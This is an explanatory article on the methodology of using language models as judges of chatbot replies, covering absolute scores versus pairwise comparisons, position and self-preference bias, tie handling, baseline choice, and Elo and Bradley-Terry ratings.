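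*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) studied whether AI advice adapts to the person's situation. The study placed each reply on two style dimensions. One runs from challenging to soothing, and the other measures whether the reply supports the person's own choices and a realistic view of the situation. Two open models, Gemma-4-31B-it and Qwen3.5-27B, judged six candidate replies to each of 300 situations.

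The judges first scored each reply separately. They then compared each one with a human-written reply to the same situation, in both orders, and judged how the two differed on each dimension. They never compared two candidate replies, so the human reply was a fixed reference point.

Among replies to the same situation, the two judges' verdicts had a correlation of 0.36 with separate scores and 0.71 with comparisons. The Spearman–Brown formula turns these correlations into a number of judge calls. If a single verdict has reliability *r*, the average of *k* verdicts has reliability

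*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

To reach a reliability of 0.8, an evaluator would need about seven calls per reply with separate scores and 1.6 with comparisons.

The real saving is probably smaller. The 0.71 appears to come from averaging the two orders, so each comparison would take two calls and the requirement would be a little over three. The separate scores also had only three steps from challenging to soothing, so they were bound to produce many ties. The formula also assumes that the extra calls are as independent as two different judges, but seven calls to Gemma would average out only its noise, not its bias.

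Separate scores were much more reliable for overall quality. The judges rated tone, understanding, truthfulness, potential harm and padding from 1 to 7, and reliability was 0.59 for replies from the same model and 0.78 for replies from different models. By the same formula, reaching 0.8 takes about three calls in the first case and little more than one in the second, so there is less to gain from comparisons.

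Reliable scores can still be wrong. After training with the most successful method, the model judges' average rating for potential harm went down, but human raters thought the new replies were more harmful than the original model's. More calls to the judges or a different format might not have revealed this.

### Features that distract the judge

A judge that has to pick a winner may pick it for a bad reason. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), using answers from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with follow-ups. The judges were two Llama and two Qwen models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. The researchers recorded which of two answers each judge favoured, had another model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering, and then had the judges assess the pair again.

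The verdict flipped in about 35% of pairwise comparisons but in only 9% of cases where the researchers derived the preference from absolute scores. The three kinds of rewriting had almost the same effect, and the larger models weren't consistently harder to distract than the smaller ones. Some of the rewrites may have improved the answers, since a longer answer can be more useful, but the researchers used the same rewrites for both formats. Similarly, Smith and colleagues found that human graders noticed length much more when they saw two chatbots side by side.

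However, absolute scores may be robust partly because they fail to separate answers of different quality. A judge that gave every answer a 6 would never change its verdict. In a second test, Tripathi and colleagues used pairs of answers that followed their formatting instructions equally well, and told the judges to consider only those instructions. Absolute scores tied on 85% to 93% of the pairs. When comparing the answers directly, the judges declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties.

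A tie was the correct verdict in that test, but for most of the ties in Landesberg's data, the labels differed. A judge that gives almost everything the same score would do well in that test but miss differences in Landesberg's data. To tell whether a judge is robust or merely insensitive, we need to know whether its scores drop when an answer gets worse.

Tripathi and colleagues therefore also made answers that broke one, two or three of the formatting instructions. They conclude that absolute scores reflect quality better than comparisons do. That conclusion may not hold for empathy, because a missing bullet point is easier to spot than a slightly colder tone. The four judge models are also old by now, and newer ones may be harder to distract.

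### Winners between near-equals

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested how stable model judges' verdicts are across repeated runs. It used 29 tasks, each with one answer from GPT-4o and one from GPT-4o-mini, chosen to be similarly good. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times and scored each answer 50 times, at temperature 1.

The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 with one judge and 0.36 with the other. When comparing the answers directly, the judges still picked winners, but on average 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from that pair's most common verdict. This flip rate was at most about 5% for half of the tasks, but above 20% for 28% of them, with a maximum of 56%. It can exceed 50% because a tie is a third possible verdict. Position bias may have caused some of the flips, since the order of the answers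 varied at random.

Yagubyan concludes that forced choices can produce a winner even when the judge's preference is weak or non-existent. This is a good reason not to rely on a single verdict. On average, it took 11 comparisons for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. Unstable verdicts are still useful if we collect enough of them because, as Thurstone saw, the split between them shows how close the two items are.

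The stable verdicts are harder to interpret. When a judge scores both answers at about 9.3 but picks the same one nearly every time, it may be detecting a real difference that the scores don't reflect, or it may have a steady bias, such as a preference for a certain layout. Yagubyan had no independent measure of which answer was better, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Landesberg's results show only that near-equal scores don't prove near-equal quality.

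### How often the two formats disagree

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Sage, a test that checks how consistent model judges are without using human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all come from Gemini-2.5-Flash.

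Feng and colleagues had thirteen judge models score each answer twice and also compare the answers in pairs. They then checked how often each judge preferred the answer it had scored higher on average. On easy questions, this agreement ranged from 46% for Claude-3-Haiku to 78% for GPT-5-Chat. On hard questions, it ranged from 20% for DeepSeek-V3 to 42% for GPT-5-Chat.

Most of the disagreements on hard questions are probably pairs where the scores tied and the comparison produced a winner, or the reverse. The figures look worse than chance, but a judge whose scores directly contradicted its comparisons 80% of the time would be very odd. If ties do explain most of the disagreements, the low figures are mostly another sign of bunching.

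Feng and colleagues suspect that the scores are at fault, because the judge lacks a well-calibrated scale of quality, whereas a comparison gives it something concrete to judge against. But the comparisons weren't very consistent either, so we can't assume they are right when the two formats disagree. On the hard questions, even the most consistent judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro, gave conflicting verdicts on 25% of pairs when the answers were swapped.

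### Five judges and a detailed rubric

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used absolute scores to evaluate 49 models on emotional support. Each model had three-turn conversations with a simulated user. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then gave a score from 1 to 10 on each of nine dimensions, using a written definition and quoting a passage to support each score. Models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and GPT families also judged a sample of 297 cases. The paper reports an "ordinal alpha" of 0.91 across the five judges.

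The alpha usually meant in studies of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ.

Here *D*ₒ is how much the judges disagree about the same conversation, and *D*ₑ is how much they would disagree if someone shuffled their scores among all the conversations. If they disagree a tenth as much as they would with shuffled scores, alpha is 0.9. As with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The ordinal version uses the order of the scores, so a 4 against a 9 counts as a bigger disagreement than an 8 against a 9.

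*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports Krippendorff's alphas between 0.29 and 0.78, with a median of 0.55, for experts judging different aspects of empathic replies, so 0.91 would be unusually high by that measure.

But "ordinal alpha" can also mean a variant of Cronbach's alpha, which measures how reliable the judges' combined score is, not how closely any two judges agree. The 0.91 looks more like this variant, because the rank correlations for individual judges were only 0.47 to 0.63. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if five judges have correlations of 0.6 with each other, their average score has a reliability of 0.88. If so, the result supports averaging five judges' scores but not relying on a single judge.

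Neither statistic measures agreement with people. On 64 real support conversations, the judges' combined scores correlated at only about 0.40 with the participants' ratings. Huang and colleagues point out that people don't agree with each other much better, at about 0.45.

The separate dimensions did reveal a difference that an overall verdict could have missed. One dimension, advice restraint, measures whether a chatbot avoids rushing to give advice when the user wants to be heard. Chatbot B's CV tips fail on this dimension if the applicant wanted sympathy. GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on advice restraint, but only 0.32 points lower on average across all nine dimensions.

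### Repairing absolute scores

The simplest fix is to ask a more specific question. When Huang and colleagues rewrote a rubric so that judges could count things instead of forming an impression, the spread between strong judges' scores fell by 85%. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, barely improved, so clear instructions can't make up for a weak judge.

An unclear scale can make judges disagree. In one study, judges scored how severely a chatbot contradicted its own character, but the prompt didn't make clear whether 10 meant a lot of contradiction or none. Claude gave 222 conversations a score of 8 or more, and GPT-5.4 gave 218 of those a score below 3. Adding more judges would not have fixed this. The prompt needed to define the scale better, and a sentence explaining each end might have been enough.

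Countable criteria can fail to measure what matters, however. If we score a chatbot on how few suggestions it makes before the user asks for any, a cold reply with no suggestions gets a perfect score. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) uses a "gate-and-severity" rubric for emotional support, which separates whether a feature is present from how strong it is. Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5 applied the rubric independently, and the researchers averaged their scores.

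Specific criteria help comparisons too. In Sage, contradictory verdicts fell by 16% when the judge wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair. *ESC-Judge* (2025) asks for a separate verdict of A, B or tie on each of nine criteria. People first tried the criteria on 50 pairs of dialogues, and any criterion with a kappa below 0.5 was reworded or dropped. *HEART* gives the judge contrasting examples of good and bad replies for each criterion.

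Another repair is to use all the judge's probabilities instead of only the most likely score. If *p*(*s*) is the probability of score *s*, the repaired score is the sum of *s* × *p*(*s*) over all scores. This is the average in the bottom row of the job applicant table, where A gets 4.20 and B gets 3.75 instead of both getting 4. *FEEL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used score probabilities and a weighted panel of several models to make ratings of emotional support more stable.

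The method requires access to the probabilities, which some companies don't provide, and it's easiest on a short scale where each score is a single token. Rounding the result to a whole number would bring back the ties. The method also has little effect if the judge writes out its reasoning first and that reasoning already concludes with a score, such as 4, because the probability of that score will then be close to 100%.

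An evaluator who can't see the probabilities can ask the judge for the score several times at a temperature above 0 and take the average. In a test on 500 prompts, Landesberg found that averaging five scores per answer cut ties for first place from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so many of the broken ties must have gone to the wrong answer. Asking again only when the top two answers were close gave 51.0% accuracy with fewer than eight calls per prompt instead of 20.

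Even a bad tie-breaker reduces ties. When Landesberg adjusted five judges' scores using the length of each answer, selection improved by 2.6 percentage points, but the better answer in a pair became 3.7 points less likely to get the higher score. Evaluators should therefore check whether a tie-breaker makes the judge more accurate, as well as whether it reduces ties.

It may be better to use the extra calls to ask different judges. In Huang and colleagues' data, the disagreement between judges was about 15 times as large as that between two runs of the same judge, so asking Claude again would mostly produce the same opinion.

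Asking the judge to reason before it answers has mixed results. In Sage, asking for an explanation generally made comparisons more consistent on the easy questions, but on the hard ones a few of the strongest models did as well or better without one. In Landesberg's test on 300 prompts, asking for step-by-step reasoning before the score reduced accuracy from 39% to 35%.

### Which format for which decision

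What to ask a model judge depends mostly on whether ties or distractions are the bigger problem. The recommendations below are starting points, and an evaluator should test them on a few dozen conversations that people have already judged.

| Decision | What to ask the judge | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two similar versions of a chatbot | Which reply or conversation is better, with ties allowed | Use many prompts and don't rely on a single verdict |
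| Choose between versions that differ in length, confidence or flattery | Separate scores on specific criteria | Check that the scores fall when a reply gets worse |
| Choose the best of several replies to one message | Separate scores, averaged over several calls or over the score probabilities | Test comparisons too, since the evidence is mixed |
| Decide whether a chatbot is good enough | Separate scores, with a written description of each end of the scale | Set the threshold using human judgements |
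| Find out whether one behaviour has changed, such as giving advice too soon | A separate score or count for that behaviour | Don't let an overall average hide the change |
| Place replies on a style dimension, such as challenging to soothing | A comparison with a fixed reference reply | Use both orders and more than one judge |
| Rank many chatbots by overall quality | Separate scores, averaged over many conversations and several judges | Include difficult conversations so that the scores don't all bunch near the top |

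## Collecting the comparisons

An evaluator using pairwise comparisons must choose how much of a conversation the judge sees, what question to ask, which chatbots to compare, and what rule to apply when the judge gives contradictory verdicts.

### Replies, conversations and simulated users

The smallest thing to compare is a single reply. Both chatbots receive the same message, so any difference the judge finds must come from the replies. This is the fairest comparison, though it misses faults that build up over several turns.

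The two replies in a comparison don't have to answer the same message. In *PAIREVAL*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2024) had a Llama 2 model compare each chatbot reply with three replies from unrelated human conversations, and scored the reply by the average probability that it was the better one. They also trained the same model to judge directly whether a reply was good. Across six sets of human ratings, the comparison scores had an average correlation of 0.585 with people's scores, against 0.498 for the direct scores. When only the order of the replies counted, the averages were 0.631 and 0.618, so comparing improved the spacing of the scores much more than the ranking.

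Whole conversations are harder to compare than single replies because they diverge. Suppose two people bring the same job rejection to chatbots A and B. A asks how the interview went, and the user describes a humiliating question about a gap in their CV. B sends a list of tips, and by the fourth turn the conversation is about fonts. The judge then has to compare how well the two chatbots handled different problems.

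In ACUTE-EVAL, judges compare two whole conversations side by side. Li and colleagues printed the human partner's lines in grey and told judges to ignore them, but a talkative partner still gives a chatbot more to respond to. With many conversations and random pairing, this only adds noise. It biases the comparison if one chatbot's conversations come from a different group of people or a different year than the other's.

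An evaluator can instead write the user's messages in advance, so that both chatbots receive the same ones. But messages written in advance can't respond to a chatbot's questions. If chatbot A asks how the interview went and the next message doesn't answer, the conversation seems disjointed, which gives an advantage to a chatbot that never asks anything.

A simulated user avoids this problem. Another language model plays the applicant, following a written persona, and responds to whatever each chatbot says. *ESC-Judge* builds such personas by sampling a source of stress, a personality and a life history, then has both chatbots hold separate sessions with the same persona. The sessions still diverge from this shared starting point. The simulated applicant might mention the CV gap to A in the second turn and never mention it to B. That difference is part of what the evaluation should measure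 if A asked a good question, but it's luck if the simulator happened to bring up the gap. Running several sessions per persona helps to distinguish the two cases.

More sessions won't help if the simulated user is unrealistic. Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) object in *AttuneBench* that synthetic prompts and outside annotators don't directly measure how a chatbot responds to a real participant's feelings. Pareto's *Introducing AttuneBench* explains that only the person in the conversation knows what they felt and what kind of reply they wanted. This is a fair objection to most of the methods here, including those whose human judges only read transcripts.

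The cheapest option is the self-chat, where a chatbot plays both sides. Li and colleagues had judges compare how engaging seven chatbots and a human were, first in conversations with people and then in self-chats. The order was the same except for Hugging Face's chatbot, which came fifth of the eight when it talked to people and last when it talked to itself, because its self-chats quickly degenerated.

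Self-chats made differences easier to detect. Nine of the pairings already had published Likert scores for engagingness, which showed significant differences in five. Pairwise comparisons of self-chats showed significant differences in all nine, but comparisons of conversations with people showed them in only three, so the gain came from the self-chats rather than the pairwise format. On another task, where chatbots discussed topics from Wikipedia, pairwise comparisons of conversations with people showed eight significant differences, while Likert scores showed six.

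### Wording the question

Li and colleagues chose their questions by testing which wording judges agreed on most. For each of two tasks, they picked one pair of conversations in which a person was clearly better than a weak, repetitive chatbot. They showed each of 13 wordings to about 20 crowdworkers and recorded the share who gave the most common answer.

| Quality | Wording with the most agreement | Wording with the least agreement |
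|---|---|---|
| Engaging | Preferred for a long conversation: 87.5% | More engaging to talk to: 82.5% |
| Interesting | If one is interesting and one boring, which is more interesting: 86.7% | More boring to talk to: 69.6% |
| Human | Sounds more human: 76.9% (tied with "more like a real person") | If one is a human and one a bot, which is the human: 71.4% |
| Knowledgeable | If one is knowledgeable and one ignorant, which is more knowledgeable: 100% | More well-informed: 85.0% |

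The method is sensible, but the results are weak evidence for these particular wordings. With 20 answers, an agreement rate of 85% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The largest gap in the table, between the two questions about interest, is only 1.3 times its standard error. Spelling out both extremes seemed to help for interest and knowledge but not for humanness, though this difference may also be chance.

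Judges can also agree when a question measures the wrong thing, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. For example, nearly everyone would agree on which of two replies is longer. An evaluator should therefore start with wordings that accurately describe the intended quality and test them on several pairs, including some close ones, before using agreement to choose between them.

Their other precautions take little effort and are worth copying. Each worker's first pair had a known answer, and the researchers excluded anyone who got it wrong. No worker judged more than a few pairs, which proved important for getting the same result twice. They also compared a chatbot with itself. The result should be close to 50–50, as it was here; otherwise, something other than quality is affecting the verdicts.

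### One verdict or several

If you ask a judge which reply is better overall, the judge has to decide what "better" means. For example, in *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024), 20 language models wrote 100 emotional dilemmas between them, answered all of them, and judged one another's answers. The test was supposed to measure emotional intelligence, but when the researchers analysed 1,000 of the judges' explanations, the common themes were actionability, clarity and structure. A judge with those priorities might well prefer practical advice to sympathy.

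Separate questions about empathy, insight and practical help make the priorities visible. The evaluator must also decide how to combine the answers, preferably before seeing them. If A wins on empathy and B wins on practical help, weighting those two answers equally produces a tie and hides both results. Someone choosing a chatbot for a support line would be better off with separate ratings for empathy and practical help.

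It also helps to check how often the winner differs between criteria. A judge that has just picked A for empathy may pick A for everything else. If so, the extra questions raise the cost and add little information.

### Hiding who wrote what

The judge shouldn't know which chatbot is which. At a minimum, this means removing names and any sentence where a chatbot mentions its maker. When human judges chat live, it also means matching the chatbots' reply speeds, as Askell and colleagues did.

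Removing names may not be enough for a model judge, since there is evidence that models recognise and prefer their own writing. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 12 of the 20 models rated themselves higher than the whole group rated them. The largest gap was for Llama-3-8B, at 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing these self-judgments hardly changed the final ranking, because each model was only one judge out of 20. An evaluator with a single judge lacks this protection and should avoid using a contestant as the judge.

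### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer the first reply, or the second, regardless of quality. If a judge always picks the first reply and the evaluator always puts the new chatbot first, the new chatbot will win every time.

Before their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the order of the replies biased the judges. They gave each of the 20 judges the same pairs of replies ten times in each order. The judges chose from a four-step scale, from A being much better to B being much better, with no option for a tie. At temperature 0, a judge gave its most common answer 96% of the time when the order stayed the same. When the order changed, it chose the same reply only 80% of the time. Repeating a question is therefore a poor test of a judge, because a biased judge can still give the same answer every time.

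Even the 80% figure was optimistic, because it came from three replies to a single dilemma, and one of those replies was deliberately generic and so easy to reject. In the main experiment, with 100 dilemmas, the average judge preferred the same reply in both orders only 49.2% of the time. The most consistent judge, Claude 3 Opus, did so 74.6% of the time, and the least consistent, Qwen1.5-32B, 23.5%.

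GPT-4o chose whichever reply came first in both orders for 47.5% of pairs, and whichever came second for only 1.7%. A judge that tossed a coin would be consistent about as often, half of the time, but it would favour each position equally. GPT-4o seems to have preferred one reply in about half of the pairs and to have chosen whichever came first in the rest.

Newer judges have the same problem. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six models judge 200 school texts for how easy they are to understand and 200 student essays for quality. GPT-5.4-mini gave contradictory verdicts on 20% of the text pairs and 27% of the essay pairs. In those cases, it chose the first text 97% of the time but the second essay 97% of the time. Because the bias changed direction between tasks, an evaluator can't measure it on one task and use that measurement to correct results on another.

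The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders. Picking the order at random takes fewer calls and removes the bias on average, but leaves noise in each verdict. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* that with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, using both orders reduced one kind of inconsistency by 17% to 44% compared with random order. Some of that reduction may come from averaging more calls. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, using both orders slightly increased the inconsistency.

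Human judges would remember the pair, so it's better to show each order to different people.

### When the two verdicts conflict

Suppose a judge compares chatbots A and B on 100 prompts, in both orders. A wins both times on 15 prompts, B wins both times on 5, and the verdicts conflict on the other 80. If the evaluator discards the conflicts, A has a win rate of 75%, which is a lead of 191 Elo points. If the evaluator counts each conflict as a tie, or half a win each, A's win rate is 55% and its lead is 35 points. The 35-point lead is a much better description because the judge usually can't tell the two chatbots apart.

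Zhao and colleagues counted conflicts as ties in their main results. When they discarded the conflicts instead, the average gap between a judge's highest-rated and lowest-rated model grew from 56 to 82 points out of 100.

Brocai and Becker give another reason to treat a conflict as a tie: conflicts happen mostly when the two items are close. With the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini was consistent on 66% of the quarter of pairs that were closest by teachers' judgments, and on 96% of the quarter that were furthest apart. A small model, Gemma-3-4B, was consistent on only 22% of all pairs. Yet its final ranking correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, about the same as the 0.69 of GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78% of pairs.

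Across all the judges and both sets of texts, consistency on the furthest pairs correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.90. The correlation for consistency on all pairs was 0.56, which wasn't statistically significant with only 12 data points. A judge that hesitates between two good replies does little harm, but one that can't reliably tell a good reply from a bad one should be replaced. Inconsistency on close pairs matters more when all the chatbots are good, because then most pairs are close.

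The emotional dilemmas fit the same pattern. People who compared answers to them agreed with one another only 51.9% of the time, but the 20 models' combined ranking correlated at 0.92 with the human ranking of nine chatbots.

A model judge may not need a tie option, because an evaluator can force a choice in each order and record a tie when the two choices conflict. Zhao and colleagues found that leaving the option out did almost no harm at temperature 0 and slightly improved consistency at some higher temperatures. Xu and colleagues found that allowing ties made position bias worse. An explicit tie option makes more sense for human judges, who normally see only one order.

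### Which chatbots to pair

Twenty chatbots make 190 pairs. Comparing every pair on 100 prompts, with the answers shown in both orders, takes 38,000 calls to the judge. Many benchmarks instead compare every chatbot with one fixed baseline, which takes 3,800 calls if the baseline is one of the twenty.

A fixed baseline works if the judge is transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C, and by about the margin that the other two results imply. Xu and colleagues tested this with 20 chatbots and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They found no cycles between chatbots, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but some win rates differed from what the others implied. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their head-to-head comparisons, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

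Such small discrepancies are enough to change the ranking when chatbots have similar scores. When the researchers used each of the 20 chatbots as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank throughout. Between any two baselines, 61% kept their rank on average. Many of these changes are probably swaps between near neighbours, so the ranking is less arbitrary than these figures suggest. Comparing all 190 pairs instead of using a fixed baseline took ten times as many comparisons, but raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena only from 95.0% to 96.4%, after a correction for length.

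A badly chosen baseline does more damage. Zhao and colleagues first tried GPT-4-0613, but nearly every other model beat it easily, and the best models became hard to tell apart. Under the Elo formula, if two chatbots are 200 Elo points apart and the baseline is 400 points below the weaker one, their win rates against it are 91% and 97%. If the baseline is halfway between them, the win rates are 36% and 64%. A gap of 28 percentage points is much easier to detect than one of 6, even allowing for the smaller random error when win rates are near 100%.

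The researchers switched the baseline to Qwen1.5-32B, which had ranked in the middle, and this separated the models much better. But Qwen1.5-110B unexpectedly came first, ahead of GPT-4o, though it was only 20th on Chatbot Arena at the time. The researchers suspect it benefited from being compared with a smaller model from its own family. They can't confirm this from the data, because each model was compared only with the baseline. Without other matches to check against, the fitted ratings always look perfectly transitive.

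*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) tested 22 baselines with more than 850,000 comparisons. A bad baseline lowered the correlation with human rankings by up to 0.30, and the choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge. The paper advises against using a baseline for three or fewer models, since comparing every pair takes little work.

As a compromise between using one opponent and using all of them, Xu and colleagues compare a new chatbot with a few. They choose these by a kind of binary search, starting near the middle of the ranking and moving to stronger or weaker opponents depending on the results. With 20 chatbots, a newcomer needs about five opponents, and the resulting rankings were nearly as good as those from comparing every pair.

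The drawback is that most of these matches are between near-equals, where position bias and other irrelevant preferences influence the verdict most. A few matches against much stronger and much weaker opponents help check the judge, because a surprising result there is more likely to be the judge's mistake.

### EQ-Bench 3 from start to finish

Samuel Paech's EQ-Bench 3 (2025) combines most of these choices in one test of emotional intelligence. According to LLM Stats' *EQ-Bench* page, it has 45 role-play scenarios, mostly with pre-written messages over three turns. The situations include parenting problems, relationship conflicts and trouble at work. Before replying, the chatbot has to say what it and the other people are thinking and feeling, and it reviews its own performance afterwards. In other tasks, it has to analyse a transcript.

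A model judge, by default Claude Sonnet 3.7, then evaluates the transcripts in two passes. In the rubric pass, it scores each transcript separately on several criteria, for about $1.50 in total. In the comparison pass, it compares two chatbots' transcripts of the same scenario and judges which is better, and by how much, on eight criteria such as empathy, depth of insight and whether the reply suits the listener. This pass costs $10 to $20. The EQ-Bench leaderboard also shows traits such as warmth and moralising, but these don't affect the Elo score.

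The comparison pass uses sparse matching, which compares a new chatbot with only some of those already on the leaderboard. Later rounds narrow down its rank. Before each comparison, the program truncates long transcripts so that the judge can't favor one just for being longer. This is crude, because it may remove a chatbot's best question if that comes near the end. The rubric pass usually keeps the full text, so the two passes don't score quite the same material.

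Paech reports in the EQ-Bench documentation that the comparisons separate chatbots much better than the rubric does, especially the strongest ones. This fits with the fact that model judges' scores tend to bunch near the top of the scale. But the comparison pass costs about 7 to 13 times as much as the rubric pass. For the same money, an evaluator could run the rubric pass many times and average the results, or use several judges. Until someone tests these alternatives, it isn't clear how much of the advantage comes from comparing and how much from the extra judging.

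The documentation's example also shows how easily self-judging can arise, because Mistral Medium 3 judges its own comparison with Mistral Large. It wins by 1273 to 1127, which corresponds to a win rate of about 70%. The 95% confidence intervals are only about 36 points either way, but they cover random error, not a judge's bias toward its own style. The result may still be right, since Mistral Medium 3 was the newer model, but the same result from a different judge would be more convincing.

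### ESC-Judge and trained annotators

*ESC-Judge* compares chatbots on emotional support, using a simulated help-seeker instead of a script. Its criteria come from the psychologist Clara Hill's model of counselling, in which the helper first explores the person's feelings, then helps them gain insight and finally helps them act. The judge compares the two sessions on separate skills within each stage. By this standard, chatbot B goes wrong by starting with the last stage.

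The model judge's verdicts matched those of annotators with PhD-level training in 85% of decisions about exploration, 83% about insight and 86% about action. That's good agreement for such a subjective task, though the raw percentages include agreement by chance, which would be about 50% if there were no ties and each chatbot won half the time.

The annotators and the model judge read the same simulated sessions, so their agreement doesn't test whether the simulated help-seekers behaved like people in distress. An evaluator could check this by having a few dozen real users talk to both chatbots, in random order, and say which one helped more. If their choices differ from the judge's, the simulated user may be unrealistic, even if the judge compared the simulated sessions correctly.

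## Turning comparisons into ratings

A win rate is enough to compare two chatbots. With three or more, a chatbot's win rate also depends on which opponents it faced, so winning 60% of comparisons against strong chatbots may be better than winning 75% against weak ones. Ratings account for the strength of the opponents.

### Elo ratings

Elo ratings change after every verdict. If *a* is chatbot A's rating and *b* is chatbot B's, A's expected score in a comparison is

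*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)).

This is 0.5 when the ratings are equal. After the verdict, A's rating becomes

*a* + *K*(*S* − *E*),

where *S* is 1 if A won, 0 if it lost and ½ for a tie. B loses whatever A gains. The step size *K* limits how far one verdict can move a rating. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, give the usual chess values as 32 for novices and 16 for experienced players.

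Suppose A and B both start at 1000, with *K* = 32, and win one comparison each. If A wins first, the ratings move to 1016 and 984. B's win is then a slight upset, so it earns 17.5 points instead of 16, and A ends at 998.5 and B at 1001.5. If B wins first, A ends up ahead, so the same two verdicts produce a different leader depending on their order.

A three-point gap hardly matters, but the order of comparisons can have a much larger effect. If A wins 50 comparisons in a row and B then wins the next 50, B finishes about 450 points ahead, which implies a 93% win rate against A. Real verdicts are rarely this lopsided, but something similar could happen if an evaluator runs all the emotional scenarios first and then all the practical ones.

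A chatbot with fixed weights doesn't change over time as a chess player does, so a verdict from January is as informative as one from yesterday. But with *K* = 32 and two equally good chatbots that only face each other, a verdict loses half its influence after about seven more comparisons. The gap between their ratings therefore keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation of about 76 points, however many comparisons the evaluator collects. With *K* = 1 the standard deviation is only about 13 points, but the ratings take hundreds of comparisons to move far from their starting values.

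### Shuffling the verdicts

Boubdir and colleagues tested this by simulating 1,000 comparisons between two chatbots and shuffling the results into different orders. When one chatbot's true chance of winning was 60% or more, the ratings were stable even with a single order. When it was close to 50%, the two ratings kept crossing, and a larger *K* made this worse. We'd expect this because the ratings wander and the gap between them is small, only 35 points for a 55% win rate and 7 for a 51% win rate.

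Their remedy is to compute the ratings for at least 100 shuffled orders and average them. They also recommend a small *K* for closely matched chatbots and a larger one when there is a clear winner. The advice on *K* is hard to apply because the evaluator would need to know how close the chatbots are before measuring it.

A small *K* can also produce the wrong ranking. In one simulation with three chatbots, A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 51% of the time. With *K* = 1 and 100 shuffles, C finished 19 points above B. With *K* = 16, B finished 8 points above C, which is about right. A likely explanation for the error at *K* = 1 is that the ratings hadn't had time to spread out, since A led B by only 153 points and a 75% win rate implies 191. Boubdir and colleagues present the error as a failure of transitivity, which is less likely because the simulated chatbots had a clear order.

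The same pattern appeared in human judgments on 400 prompts. Flan-T5-XXL beat the smaller Flan-T5-XL 64% to 36%, and its lead was stable at every setting. Two Dolly models split their comparisons 51% to 49%, and their ratings were unstable until the researchers averaged over 100 shuffles with a fairly small *K*.

Shuffling removes only the error that comes from the order of the verdicts. After 100 shuffles with *K* = 1, the simulated ratings had standard errors of about half a point, but a new set of 1,000 verdicts on two evenly matched chatbots could easily move the gap between them by 20 points.

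### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model uses the same formula as Elo for the chance that A beats B, but treats the ratings as fixed unknown numbers. Fitting the model means finding the ratings that make the whole set of verdicts most probable. The likelihood of a set of ratings is the product of the probabilities they give to each verdict, so the order of the verdicts doesn't affect the result.

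Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and B beats C in 60 of 100. If *p* is the chance that A beats B and *q* is the chance that B beats C, the likelihood is

*p*^60 × (1 − *p*)^40 × *q*^60 × (1 − *q*)^40.

The verdicts are most probable when *p* and *q* are both 0.6, which means odds of 1.5 to 1. Each rating gap is therefore 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. Setting C at 1000 puts B at 1070 and A at 1141. The verdicts are about 56 times as probable under these ratings as under three equal ratings.

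The model predicts how often A will beat C even though no one has compared them. The odds multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so A should beat C about 69% of the time.

Suppose someone runs that comparison and A wins only 60 out of 100. No three ratings can produce 60% in all three pairs. The best fit is a gap of 47 points between neighbours, which predicts that A beats B 57% of the time, B beats C 57% and A beats C 63%. These ratings match each chatbot's total number of wins (A's is 120 out of 200), but not the results of the individual pairs. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, all by 60 to 40, the three chatbots would get equal ratings.

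With more chatbots, a computer finds the ratings by repeated adjustment. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark that rates model judges by how well they do on pairs of conversations, uses a simple version. Each competitor has a strength, and its chance of beating an opponent is its strength divided by the sum of their two strengths. To update a competitor's strength, the program divides its total wins by a sum over its opponents. Each opponent adds to that sum the number of matches between the two competitors, divided by their combined strength. In the original example, with no comparisons between A and C, the strengths are 2.25, 1.5 and 1. B has 100 wins, and its sum is 100/3.75 + 100/2.5 = 66.7. Since 100/66.7 is 1.5, B's strength stays the same, as it should once the ratings are right.

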